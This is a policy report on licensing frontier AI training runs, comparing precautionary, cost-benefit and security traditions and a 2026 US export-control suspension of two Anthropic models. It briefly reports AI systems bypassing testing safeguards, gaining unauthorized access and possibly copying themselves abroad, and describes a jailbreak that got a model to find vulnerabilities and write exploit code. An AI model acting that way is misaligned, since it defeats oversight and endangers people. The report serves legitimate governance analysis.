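# The standard of proof for licensing frontier AI among states that judge risk differently

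## What states would have to agree on before licensing frontier AI

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence systems of its time, so a model at the frontier one year is ordinary a couple of years later. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build them. The model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn text or images into an answer. Developers produce the weights through a training run rather than writing them by hand. During the run, thousands of specialised chips process enormous quantities of data for weeks or months while an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights to bring the model's output closer to a target. Developers can forecast fairly well how a run's average error will fall as they add chips and data, but they are much worse at forecasting which new abilities the model will gain.

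A pre-training licence would be a permission that a developer must hold before it starts training a model. As of December 2026, no international body issues such licences and no treaty provides for them. In this report, "the agency" is the proposed licensing body, "the applicant" is the developer or sponsoring state that requests a licence, and "the reviewers" are the experts and officials who judge the application for the agency.

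The agency's reviewers would have to examine a plan, whereas a medicines regulator examines a substance that already exists. Reviewers could look at tests on the applicant's earlier models, the amount of computation it plans to use, its security, and the conditions under which it would stop the training run. The agency would act this early because some harms can occur before release. Thieves can copy the weights, the developer can use the model internally, and the model can misbehave during testing. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) says that capable systems have recently bypassed testing safeguards and gained unauthorized access to real-world systems. An agency could also license in stages, letting a run start and requiring pauses for tests at set points. Reviewers could then examine a partly trained model, but the regime would be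 more intrusive.

### Four choices inside "safe enough"

Whether a run is safe enough sounds like one question for scientists. It contains four choices that scientists cannot make on a government's behalf.

The burden of proof determines who loses if the evidence is not good enough, the applicant who says the run is safe or the reviewers who say it is dangerous. The level of protection is how much risk a state is willing to accept. Two governments can agree that a run carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster and still disagree about allowing it. The standard of proof is how convincing the evidence must be before the side with the burden wins. In common-law countries, a civil claim must be more likely true than not, while a criminal charge must be proved beyond reasonable doubt. States would also have to agree on whether reviewers count all the risk connected with a new model or only its marginal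 risk, which is the risk it adds compared with a baseline such as models already available. On these questions, some governments lean towards precaution, some weigh costs against benefits, and some put national security first.

In a hypothetical case, a company applies for permission to train a model with ten times the computation of its last one. The last model gave trained biologists modest help with the steps towards a dangerous virus, and a model that anyone can download gives nearly as much. Twenty experts estimated the chance that the new model will contribute to a catastrophe. Seventeen put it under 1 in 1,000, including eight who put it under 1 in 10,000. When asked only how much the new model would add to the risk from models already in circulation, nineteen put the figure under 1 in 1,000, including twelve who put it under 1 in 10,000.

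Reviewer A approves the application and Reviewer B refuses it, though B accepts every fact in the file. Neither has made an error. If the applicant bears the burden of proof, and if the share of the panel that approves can be used as a measure of confidence (a crude assumption), the outcome depends on the settings.

| Limit on risk | Confidence required | Risk counted | Experts under the limit | Outcome |
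|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | more likely than not | all | 17 of 20 | approve |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95 percent | all | 17 of 20 | refuse |
| 1 in 10,000 | more likely than not | all | 8 of 20 | refuse |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95 percent | added only | 19 of 20 | approve |
| 1 in 10,000 | more likely than not | added only | 12 of 20 | approve |

The outcome can depend on who bears the burden of proof. With a limit of 1 in 1,000, all risk counted and 95 percent confidence required, the applicant is refused a licence if it must prove safety, because there is only 85 percent confidence that the risk is under the limit. If reviewers must prove danger instead, they need 95 percent confidence that the risk exceeds the limit. They have only 15 percent, so the applicant gets its licence. More generally, let *c* be the confidence required and *p* the confidence that the risk is under the limit. The case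 for safety succeeds when *p* ≥ *c*, and the case for danger succeeds when 1 − *p* ≥ *c*. When neither succeeds, the burden of proof alone decides the outcome. At *c* = 0.5, this never happens. At *c* = 0.95, it happens whenever *p* is between 0.05 and 0.95. Experts disagree so widely about frontier AI that this range would include a great many applications.

Given the present state of the science, real applications would fall into that gap. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the heads of the UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, wrote to the prime minister on 29 November 2026 that there are "no known methods for ensuring" that a model consistently does what its developers intend. An applicant who had to prove that a model does so would fail today, however careful. Reviewers who had to prove danger would also struggle.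 In the same letter, which the prime minister read from in an exchange transcribed in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the institute called it "highly uncertain" how far AI will go in building its own successors.

Reviewers will sometimes license a run that proves dangerous (a false approval) or reject one that would have been safe (a false refusal). On the same evidence, a stricter standard reduces false approvals but increases false refusals, and only better evidence can reduce both. False refusals are also harder to learn from. A disaster reveals a false approval, but a rejected run never takes place, so nobody finds out that it would have been harmless. Officials who learned only from their visible mistakes would therefore drift towards refusing, while applicants with billions at stake would push for approval.

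The agency would also need thresholds to decide which training runs to oversee and when a run must stop. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, for example a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an event that kills a thousand people. A capability threshold is a limit on what a model can do, such as guiding a novice through making a nerve agent, and serves as a stand-in for risk. A compute threshold is a limit on the amount of calculation in a training run, measured in floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers.

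Of compute, capability and risk, only compute can be firmly measured before a training run begins, because the developer has to plan its chips in advance. Reviewers can test capability during and after the run, while risk remains an estimate throughout. Compute is also the crudest guide of the three, because better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less of it. The European Union already has a compute threshold in law. Under its AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk". The developer then has extra duties but doesn't need a licence to train.

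### Why a strict national standard may not protect the state that sets it

States tolerate different standards for most hazards. A government that distrusts another country's beef or medicines can ban them, and its own people then bear most of the consequences, good and bad. An import ban would not protect them from a catastrophe caused by a training run that another state has licensed, because an engineered virus could spread across borders and an AI system could copy itself onto servers abroad. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) accepted in November that frontier models "transcend national borders in their development, deployment and impact", and that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

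A strict state can protect its citizens far more by changing a lenient neighbour's rule than by tightening its own. Suppose two states license one run each. The strict state accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance of a global catastrophe and the lenient one accepts 1 in 100. If the runs are independent, the chance that at least one goes wrong is 1 − (0.9999 × 0.99), or about 1.01 percent, and both populations face that risk. If the strict state bans its own run, the chance falls to 1.00 percent, whereas if the lenient state halves its risk, the chance falls to 0.51 percent.

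The argument covers only harms that cross borders, since national regulators can deal with a biased hiring tool or an unreliable medical chatbot where people use it. It will not persuade a government that puts the chance of catastrophe near zero, because that government has no reason to let foreign reviewers near its companies. A single standard would also make the agency's mistakes binding on everyone, with no neighbouring regulator whose different decision could reveal them. A common floor, meaning a minimum standard that every member must meet and may exceed, requires less agreement, but a stricter member would still face the risk from training runs elsewhere that barely meet it.

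### Proposals and talks up to December 2026

In May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then leading OpenAI, suggested in *Governance of superintelligence* that projects above some threshold of capability or computing resources should answer to an authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with powers to inspect, require audits and restrict deployment. Robert Trager and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed an organisation that would certify whole states instead of individual projects. Its members would refuse imports whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified states, and could also deny those states specialised chips. The import ban would penalise uncertified states but would not stop a dangerous training run, so control over chips matters more where the fear is catastrophe.

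In July 2026 Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who head rival developers, each published a plan. Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, found that they agreed on independent testing and on a body led by the United States, but disagreed about Washington's role. A US-led body would sharpen the problem of differing levels of protection, because other states would have to rely on the United States' judgement of what is acceptable.

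Governments have so far produced political statements. In September 2025, European lawmakers, Nobel laureates and former heads of state urged them to agree on binding "red lines" by 2026, Armangau (2025) reported from the UN General Assembly. The UN's members held their first dedicated meeting on AI governance in Geneva in July 2026, according to the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). The text closest to the idea of an agency is the call that the leaders of Norway and Finland launched on 21 September 2026. It had the support of 22 leaders from 20 countries at its launch, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). The version that the Dutch government released a day later had the backing of leaders and ministers from 21 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore,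 and of the European Commission.

The signatories asked companies for transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents and give countries in every region access to trusted evaluation. They also asked UN members to consider founding an international institution that could write standards, make verification possible and call governments together once models pass certain capability thresholds.

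The statement's proposal is well short of licensing. Testing would take place after training and before release. The institution could call states together, but the signatories did not propose that it should approve or refuse anything, and they did not specify a numerical threshold. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India had not signed by 22 September. Their absence is the bigger gap, because a licensing scheme without the states that host the leading developers would have few applications to review. Other leaders can still sign the statement.

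The Dutch foreign ministry listed nine governments, including the UK, France and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, as signing the Paris Declaration on 9 November. A news report the next day counted six governments and ten companies. The signatories committed themselves to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and to publishing the non-sensitive results in a standard format. The developers promised mechanisms to shut a model down, "including during training and internal use", which is the closest the declaration comes to covering the training run itself. But the safety standards that developers must meet are still those that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise, so each state chooses its own level of protection. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, noted the absence of shared risk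 limits and reported the French group CeSIA's complaint that the text lacks teeth. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussions.

The UK wants to go further when it takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out Andy Burnham's aim of a "Manchester Compact" around four guardrails. Humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing those risks; and AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors. The AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises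 international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that ministers have put this effort ahead of a dedicated AI law at home. Checking that a developer manages its risks is different from deciding whether it may begin, and the four guardrails don't settle who would have to prove what.

Burnham's plan also depends on the US and China, which have both kept their distance. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) says Britain needs both on board, but the White House opposes global governance of AI, according to EconoTimes' *UK Plans to Center AI in 2027 G20 Presidency*. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), citing Politico, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable as obstacles.

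After a summit in September 2026, the US announced a bilateral dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). When Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China's account referred to keeping AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026). Bessent said the leaders had also agreed on human involvement in every military decision made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements from the talks (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, November 2026).

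## How precautionary, cost-benefit and security-driven governments decide about risk

Governments usually decide how much risk to accept and how much proof to demand by following legal habits formed in earlier disputes over food, medicines, factories and weapons. Officials in the precautionary tradition ask whether there is good reason to worry, those in the cost-benefit tradition ask whether a restriction's benefits justify its costs, and those in the security tradition ask what an enemy could do with the technology. The traditions also differ over what counts as evidence, what to do without it and who makes the final decision. The European Union, the United States and China each have a reputation for one tradition, but all three also use the others.

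### The precautionary tradition

The EU's treaties name the precautionary principle without defining it. The European Commission explained it in its *Communication on the precautionary principle* (2000), partly to assure trading partners that it would not be used as disguised protectionism. Authorities may invoke the principle once scientists have identified a potentially dangerous effect but cannot determine the risk with enough certainty. They then ask whether there are reasonable grounds for concern that the effect would be inconsistent with the level of protection the EU has chosen.

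The Commission wanted precautionary measures to be based on more than a vague fear. It asked for a scientific evaluation as complete as the data allow, with the uncertainty stated at each stage. It also wanted officials to consider minority views among scientists if the minority is credible. In the hypothetical case of the twenty experts, three did not put the risk of the training run under 1 in 1,000. Under the Commission's approach, their opinion could justify a restriction even though the other seventeen disagreed.

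When the evidence is missing, officials may restrict the activity provisionally, fund research, warn the public or take no action. A restriction must be proportionate to the chosen level of protection, treat similar cases alike and stay open to revision. Officials must also examine the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, although the Commission put public health ahead of economic considerations. It left the final choice to politicians, calling the judgement of acceptable risk an "eminently political responsibility".

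The EU's AI rules partly follow this pattern. Developers whose models pass the AI Act's compute threshold must assess and reduce systemic risks unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. Most leading developers do so by following a Code of Practice, summarised in *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026). Signatories must manage risks from weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They should normally bring in independent evaluators for each new model, and the Code recommends giving them at least twenty business days of access before release. A company that declines to sign, as Meta did, must show by other means that it complies with the Act. Developers must therefore produce the evidence, but they set their own criteria for acceptable risk.

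### The cost-benefit tradition

American regulators usually have to justify a restriction before they impose it. Under President Clinton's Executive Order 12866 (1993), an agency may adopt a rule only after a reasoned determination that its benefits justify its costs. The Office of Management and Budget, which reviews major rules for the president, sets out the method for comparing benefits and costs in Circular A-4, which it published in 2003 and replaced in November 2023. In January 2025 President Trump directed the office, in Executive Order 14192, to withdraw the replacement and reinstate the 2003 text.

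The change of version affects how agencies value preventing distant disasters. Under the reinstated 2003 text, they discount future effects at both 3 and 7 percent a year, while the 2023 text had a main rate of 2 percent. Preventing a death fifty years from now counts for 37 percent as much as preventing one today at a rate of 2 percent, 23 percent at 3 percent and about 3 percent at 7 percent. Agencies may add a lower rate where a rule affects later generations, but a rule against a far-off catastrophe still looks less worthwhile under the 2003 text than under the 2023 one.

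This tradition prefers evidence in the form of monetary estimates with probabilities attached. Agencies have to describe the need for a rule, compare alternatives and, for rules with yearly effects above $1 billion, analyse the uncertainty formally. If they can't estimate a benefit, they can run a break-even calculation. Suppose a licensing rule would cost $10 billion a year and the catastrophe it guards against would kill a million people. An agency that values each death avoided at $10 million would put the loss at $10 trillion. If *C* is the yearly cost and *L* the loss, the rule pays for itself when it lowers the yearly chance of catastrophe by at least *C*/*L*, here 1 in 1,000. An official who thinks the yearly chance is only 1 in 10,000 would reject the rule, because even removing the whole risk wouldn't justify the cost. One who thinks the chance is 1 in 50 would accept the rule if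 it removed at least a twentieth of the risk. The calculation shows that they disagree about the probability of catastrophe, but it can't settle which of them is right.

When uncertainty could change the result, agencies should also consider doing more research before they regulate, because a wrong decision may do more harm than a late one. That advice suits stable hazards, but frontier AI keeps changing. The head of the regulating agency makes the decision, the White House reviews it, and companies can challenge it in court.

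Circular A-4 governs regulations, but not voluntary programmes or a letter to a single company. The United States used both to deal with frontier AI in 2026, so it handled its most serious AI cases of that year largely outside the cost-benefit tradition for which it is best known.

### The security tradition

Security officials ask which adversaries could obtain a technology and what they could do with it, and often consider a plausible route to serious harm reason enough to act. Their evidence may be an intelligence report or a single demonstration, and they often keep it secret because publishing it would help the adversary or reveal a source. A lack of evidence does little to reassure them, since a capable adversary hides its work. Ministers and security agencies make the decisions, and courts see little of the evidence.

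The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the US Commerce Department require licences for sending sensitive civilian technology abroad or sharing it with foreign nationals in the United States. The department can notify an individual company that it needs a licence because of an "unacceptable risk" that foreign military intelligence will obtain its product. There is no numerical threshold for "unacceptable". Congress also exempted decisions under the Act from most of the general law on how agencies make decisions and how courts review them.

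China's National Security Law (2015) provides for security reviews of key technologies and of information technology products that affect or may affect national security. Chinese lawmakers use the word "security" more broadly than American ones. They treat political security as fundamental, so control over public opinion counts as a security matter alongside defence against foreign powers. A treaty clause that let states refuse a training run "on security grounds" would therefore mean different things in Beijing and Washington.

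### Fable 5 and Mythos 5 go offline

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the news pushed a White House that had opposed AI regulation towards reviewing models before release. Kevin Hassett, director of the president's National Economic Council, described a process in which developers would release such models only "after they've been proven safe".

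President Trump signed a much milder order on 2 June. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, lets developers volunteer their most capable models for government review. Its section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence to develop or release a model.

Anthropic launched two versions of a new model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive work. A person close to the company said in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release.

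Three days later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Until further notice, the company would need a licence to provide either model to "any 'foreign person' wherever located" (quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). The restriction covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

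Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Bloomberg found that he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow "jailbreak", a way of prompting a model past its safeguards. The report behind the order came from Amazon researchers. Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) recounts that Amazon's chief executive had passed their findings to the Treasury secretary within the previous day.

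Anthropic argued that the jailbreak added no marginal risk because it gave an attacker nothing new. The Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that three less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models Anthropic tried could produce the exploit. Anthropic also warned that applying the government's standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases across the industry. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions. Officials published no reasoning, so it is unknown whether they had compared Fable 5 with existing models or thought the comparison irrelevant.

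The company and the government talked almost daily for two weeks. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again, after determining that appropriate safeguards were in place. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocked more harmless requests. Government testers had examined the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic said the testers found both extraordinarily strong.

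If Anthropic is right, the order was a false refusal that denied millions of users access for eighteen days and produced a filter against a trivial weakness. The order may have prevented serious harm if the government knew of a real attempt by a foreign service to obtain the model. Outsiders cannot tell which is true. Anthropic is the source for most of the public technical evidence and had a lot of money at stake. Politics makes the case harder to judge, because the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in March after it sought limits on military use of its models. Rasser, who doesn't rely on the theory that the order was retaliation, thinks even a sound technical case needed a structured process to test it.

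An export control expert told Reuters that Lutnick's department had never before used its authority over emerging technologies in this way. Other specialists doubted that the authority applied, since a user abroad sends questions to a model on an American server and the software never leaves the country. An Anthropic customer sued on 23 June, claiming that the order exceeded the government's legal authority.

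The order did not specify two of the four choices in a licensing standard, the level of protection and the standard of proof. The company had to satisfy the department before the models could return, and the two sides disagreed about whether to count all the risk or only the added risk. This dispute concerned a finished model that experts could test within days, but a licensing agency would face the same disagreement over a model that did not yet exist.

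Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed keeping emergency powers while requiring officials to show their evidence, though no such rule is in force. Under its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a government order to halt development or release would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless officials asked a court to extend it. The court would need "substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm". Judges can examine secret evidence in closed session, so officials could rely on classified intelligence.

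### The American pre-release review

While Fable 5 was still offline, the government reviewed OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6. On 26 June the company released it to a short list of approved partners. According to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI accepted the arrangement but did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default".

The administration finished a general framework in early August under the June order. Under that order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's main electronic intelligence service, defines a "covered frontier model" using a classified test of cyber capabilities. A developer that takes part gives the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and helps officials choose those partners.

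The White House has not published the framework. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) found that neither the public nor much of the industry knew which models it covers, what the thresholds are or who the partners are. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) cites people briefed on the framework, who said it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either phrase, and excludes open models that anyone can download. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to public release, so the review comes long after the training run and offers little evidence of how Washington would judge a plan to train. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the system a "de facto" licence.

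The framework is legally voluntary, but critics dispute whether it is voluntary in practice. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from a left-leaning think tank, calls it voluntary "in name only", and ARI asserts that the administration regularly prevents releases on unspecified criteria. Both groups are campaigning to change the rules, but a company that watched Anthropic lose its best product overnight has a strong reason to take part.

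The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside reviewer to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres with security clearance assess the standard independently. That would let more people see the evidence without making it public, and an international agency would need a similar compromise if its members shared secret evidence.

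### The Dutch reaction

Dutch members of parliament asked their government whether Europeans had lost access to Fable 5 purely through a domestic American decision, without any European say or right of appeal. The state secretary for economic affairs, Aerdts (2026), answered yes, but pointed out that users everywhere had lost access. The US government had not told the Dutch cabinet in advance.

Aerdts did not argue that the Americans had misjudged the risk, and the cabinet could hardly have done so without the evidence. Her answers were mostly about dependence. Europe had no model comparable to Fable or Mythos, she wrote, so the Netherlands wanted to build up European capacity and work with like-minded countries on access. The direct effect on Dutch competitiveness was small because good alternatives remained and the ban was short, though similar decisions in future might affect it differently.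 When asked how the country was preparing for such a decision, she offered to brief parliament confidentially.

The Dutch government also released the September call for stronger international control of frontier models. It therefore has two complaints that are in tension. Foreign developers can endanger the Netherlands by releasing a model, and a foreign government can harm it by withdrawing one. An agency could address both, but only if a refusal came with reasons that other members could examine.

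### China's rules for frontier models

China's binding rules apply mainly when a company offers a model to the public. Seven agencies led by the Cyberspace Administration of China issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Providers whose services can shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. Although this is formally a filing requirement, in practice regulators test the model themselves and can delay its launch, so it works much like a licence. The Cyberspace Administration counted 302 generative AI services that had completed the process by the end of 2024.

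A technical document from February 2024, since developed into a national standard, set numerical thresholds for the assessment. A provider tests its model with at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The provider also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of them. Many of the listed dangers concern political content, and others include discrimination, commercial violations and breaches of privacy. The thresholds set firm limits on the rate of forbidden answers, which testers can measure. A 90 percent pass rate would be far too low for questions about building a biological weapon, where one useful answer might be enough to help someone build one.

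The Interim Measures exempt companies and institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they do not cover training runs or a developer's internal use of a powerful model. Ethics rules in force since December 2023 can apply before release. They require research institutions and companies to send certain projects to an ethics committee and then to outside experts, including projects on highly autonomous decision systems in settings that could endanger safety or health. Officials might interpret this category to cover some frontier research, but they did not design it for large training runs.

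Chinese policy documents discuss catastrophic risk. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025), which a national standards committee helped to prepare, covers loss of control over AI and AI assistance with weapons of mass destruction, but it is only guidance. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commit the state to closer monitoring of AI risks but do not require a licence to train AI models.

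American opponents of pre-release review often cite China as a warning. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, says Beijing has a veto over which AI products its citizens can use and fears that Washington could come to resemble it. At the release stage, both governments can delay a model and neither fully explains its decisions. But the American test measures skill at cyberattacks, while much of the Chinese one measures obedience to political limits. A pass on either test would give a foreign reviewer little evidence about the risk of the next training run.

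### Testing the stereotypes

*Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* (James Hammitt, Jonathan Wiener and colleagues, 2005) tested the common belief that Europeans regulate early and Americans wait for proof. Earlier researchers had usually compared a few famous disputes, which are bound to show large differences because cases where the two sides agree get little news coverage. Hammitt and colleagues instead listed almost 3,000 risks to health, safety and the environment, drew 100 at random, and coded whether European or American rules on each were stricter in every year from 1970 to 2004.

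Averaged over the sample, European and American rules did not differ significantly in precaution. European rules became modestly stricter relative to American ones after about 1990, but the most common pattern for an individual risk was no change in relative strictness, either because the two sides had been equally strict throughout or because one had always been stricter.

*The Reality of Precaution* (2011), a book edited by Wiener, Michael Rogers, Hammitt and Peter Sand, combined this sample with detailed case studies. The contributors found that Europe and the United States were about equally precautionary overall, that each was more precautionary about particular risks, and that each borrowed a good deal from the other. During the mad cow epidemic, for example, European governments were stricter about beef, but in 1999 the US Food and Drug Administration asked blood banks to turn away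 anyone who had spent six months in Britain during the epidemic, before anyone had shown that blood could transmit the human form of the disease.

David Vogel disagreed in *The Politics of Precaution* (2012), arguing that the United States had generally set stricter health and environmental rules than Europe until about 1990, and that Europe had set the stricter ones since. The findings conflict less than they seem to, because Vogel studied prominent political controversies, while Hammitt and colleagues sampled hazards at random, so obscure ones were as likely to be chosen as famous ones. Frontier AI is a very prominent hazard, so Vogel's cases may be the better guide to how fiercely governments will argue over it. The random sample is better evidence that no government has a fixed tolerance for risk.

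The AI rules of 2026 do not fit either account well. CSIS found that the EU's regime covers more models, more kinds of risk and a wider set of harms than American state laws. Those laws, such as California's and New York's, reserve the word "catastrophic" for events with more than 50 to 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Europe's written rules are therefore more cautious, but the US government took a model away from its users worldwide on a suspicion it would not document, ten days after the president had said he did not intend to license AI. China strictly regulates what chatbots may say but mostly does not regulate training.

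### What the mixture means for negotiators

States already choose their approach to risk hazard by hazard, which seems to make a licensing agreement easier than if each government had one philosophy of risk and at least two of the three had to give theirs up. Negotiators could write separate tests for biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and base each on the approach that members already take to similar dangers. The United States requires proof of safety before it approves a medicine, so its delegates cannot call such a requirement foreign to American law. The Commission's own communication commits Europeans to weighing the downsides of refusing a licence.

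Splitting the hazards creates two problems. A single training run can pose all of them, so the agency would still need a rule for an application that passes two tests and fails the third. Members would also fight over classification, because whoever gets a risk labelled a security matter gains the right to keep the evidence secret. Lutnick's order concerned the cyber abilities of a commercial product, which a civilian regulator could have tested in the open, but labelling it a matter of foreign military intelligence excluded everyone else from the decision.

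Flexibility also makes governments hard to predict. Washington reversed its position in June without any change in the law, so a negotiator who relied on its reputation, or even its statutes, would have misjudged what it was about to do. A treaty that sets the procedure, including who must see the evidence and how soon, would bind governments through such changes better than a shared statement of principle, which each member could reinterpret as its fears shifted.

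## Whether applicants must show safety or reviewers must show danger

For some applications, reviewers will read the whole file, question the developer's staff, commission their own tests and still not know whether the run is safe enough. The agency will have to decide anyway. A treaty could require the agency to refuse in such cases, which puts the burden of proof on the applicant, or to approve, which puts it on the reviewers.

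Who bears the burden of proof matters only when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose an agency receives 100 applications over several years. The evidence shows that 30 are safe enough and 10 are too dangerous, but leaves 60 undecided, 6 of which would end in serious harm. If applicants must show safety, the agency refuses all 60, which prevents the 6 accidents but also blocks 54 runs that would have been fine. If reviewers must show danger, it approves all 60, including the 6 that end in serious harm. Whether 54 useful models are worth 6 accidents depends on how bad the accidents are, so a government that is worried about faulty products will want a different default from one that is worried about a pandemic.

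### Producing evidence and persuading reviewers

The burden of proof combines two duties that different parties can hold. One is the duty to produce evidence, by running tests and giving reviewers access to files. The other is the duty to persuade, and whoever holds it loses if the reviewers remain undecided after seeing all the evidence. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the largest models to produce evidence, but they don't have to persuade anyone before they start training.

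Negotiators could probably agree first on the duty to produce evidence. A government that refuses to presume its companies dangerous can still accept that they should hand over test results, because nobody else has them. But which side has the duty to persuade affects how much evidence a company wants to find. If reviewers must show danger, a company that suspects its model could help to make a virus has a reason to skip the expensive study that would confirm it. Reviewers would therefore need a long list of compulsory tests, written before anyone knows what the model can do. If the company must show safety, a missing study counts against it, and the list can be shorter.

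### The case for making applicants show safety

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that regulators name categories of risk and set a limit for each, and that developers show their activities keep the risk below it. Its illustrative limit for a global security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons is 1 in 100,000. A developer could use behavioural evidence (what a model does when testers probe it), cognitive evidence (what researchers find in its internal workings) and developmental evidence (how the developer designed the training process to make the model safe). It could also present evidence about its security, safety culture and ability to respond to an emergency.

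A clean record would not be enough to show safety. Wasil and colleagues quote the physicist Richard Feynman on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers had seen damage to the rocket's seals on earlier flights that landed safely, and Feynman thought those landings did not guarantee that later flights would be safe, since nobody fully understood the damage. A developer that has finished ten training runs without a disaster is in a similar position if it can't explain why they went well.

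One reason to put the burden of proof on the applicant is that it has the relevant information. It knows how its last forecasts turned out, which algorithms it has improved since and who can access its servers. This reason is weaker before a training run than before a release, because the applicant doesn't yet know what the new model will be able to do either. But it is still the only party that can find out cheaply, for example by training smaller versions first.

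The applicant also stands to gain from the training run, while much of any harm would fall on people who do not. If the regulator refuses a licence when in doubt, the company has a commercial reason to pay for research that would remove the doubt. Otherwise, the company can leave that research to the regulator, which has less money and fewer specialists.

The last reason to make applicants show safety is that some harm can't be undone. A company that is refused a license can come back in six months with better evidence, but no agency can recall stolen weights or an engineered virus. Opponents can answer that a refusal may also be hard to undo if a rival uses those six months to take a permanent lead. The argument from irreversibility is therefore strongest for harms on the scale of a pandemic and fairly weak for ordinary ones.

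### What a clean test result proves

Several AI companies have published safety frameworks that commit them to testing each new model for dangerous capabilities and adding safeguards if it crosses a threshold. In *Taking control*, Miotti (2025) claims that these policies reverse the usual burden of proof, because they presume that a model is safe until auditors find danger, whereas companies in other high-risk industries must first give evidence of safety. Miotti, who works for the campaign group Control AI, wants regulators to demand such evidence before a company develops any model above a certain amount of computation.

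Miotti is right that, under a framework of this kind, a company whose tests find nothing carries on by default. But the company usually has to run the tests, so it does have a duty to produce evidence, and it must do more once a model crosses the threshold. The burden of persuasion shifts to the company when a test comes back positive, and Miotti objects that this may be too late.

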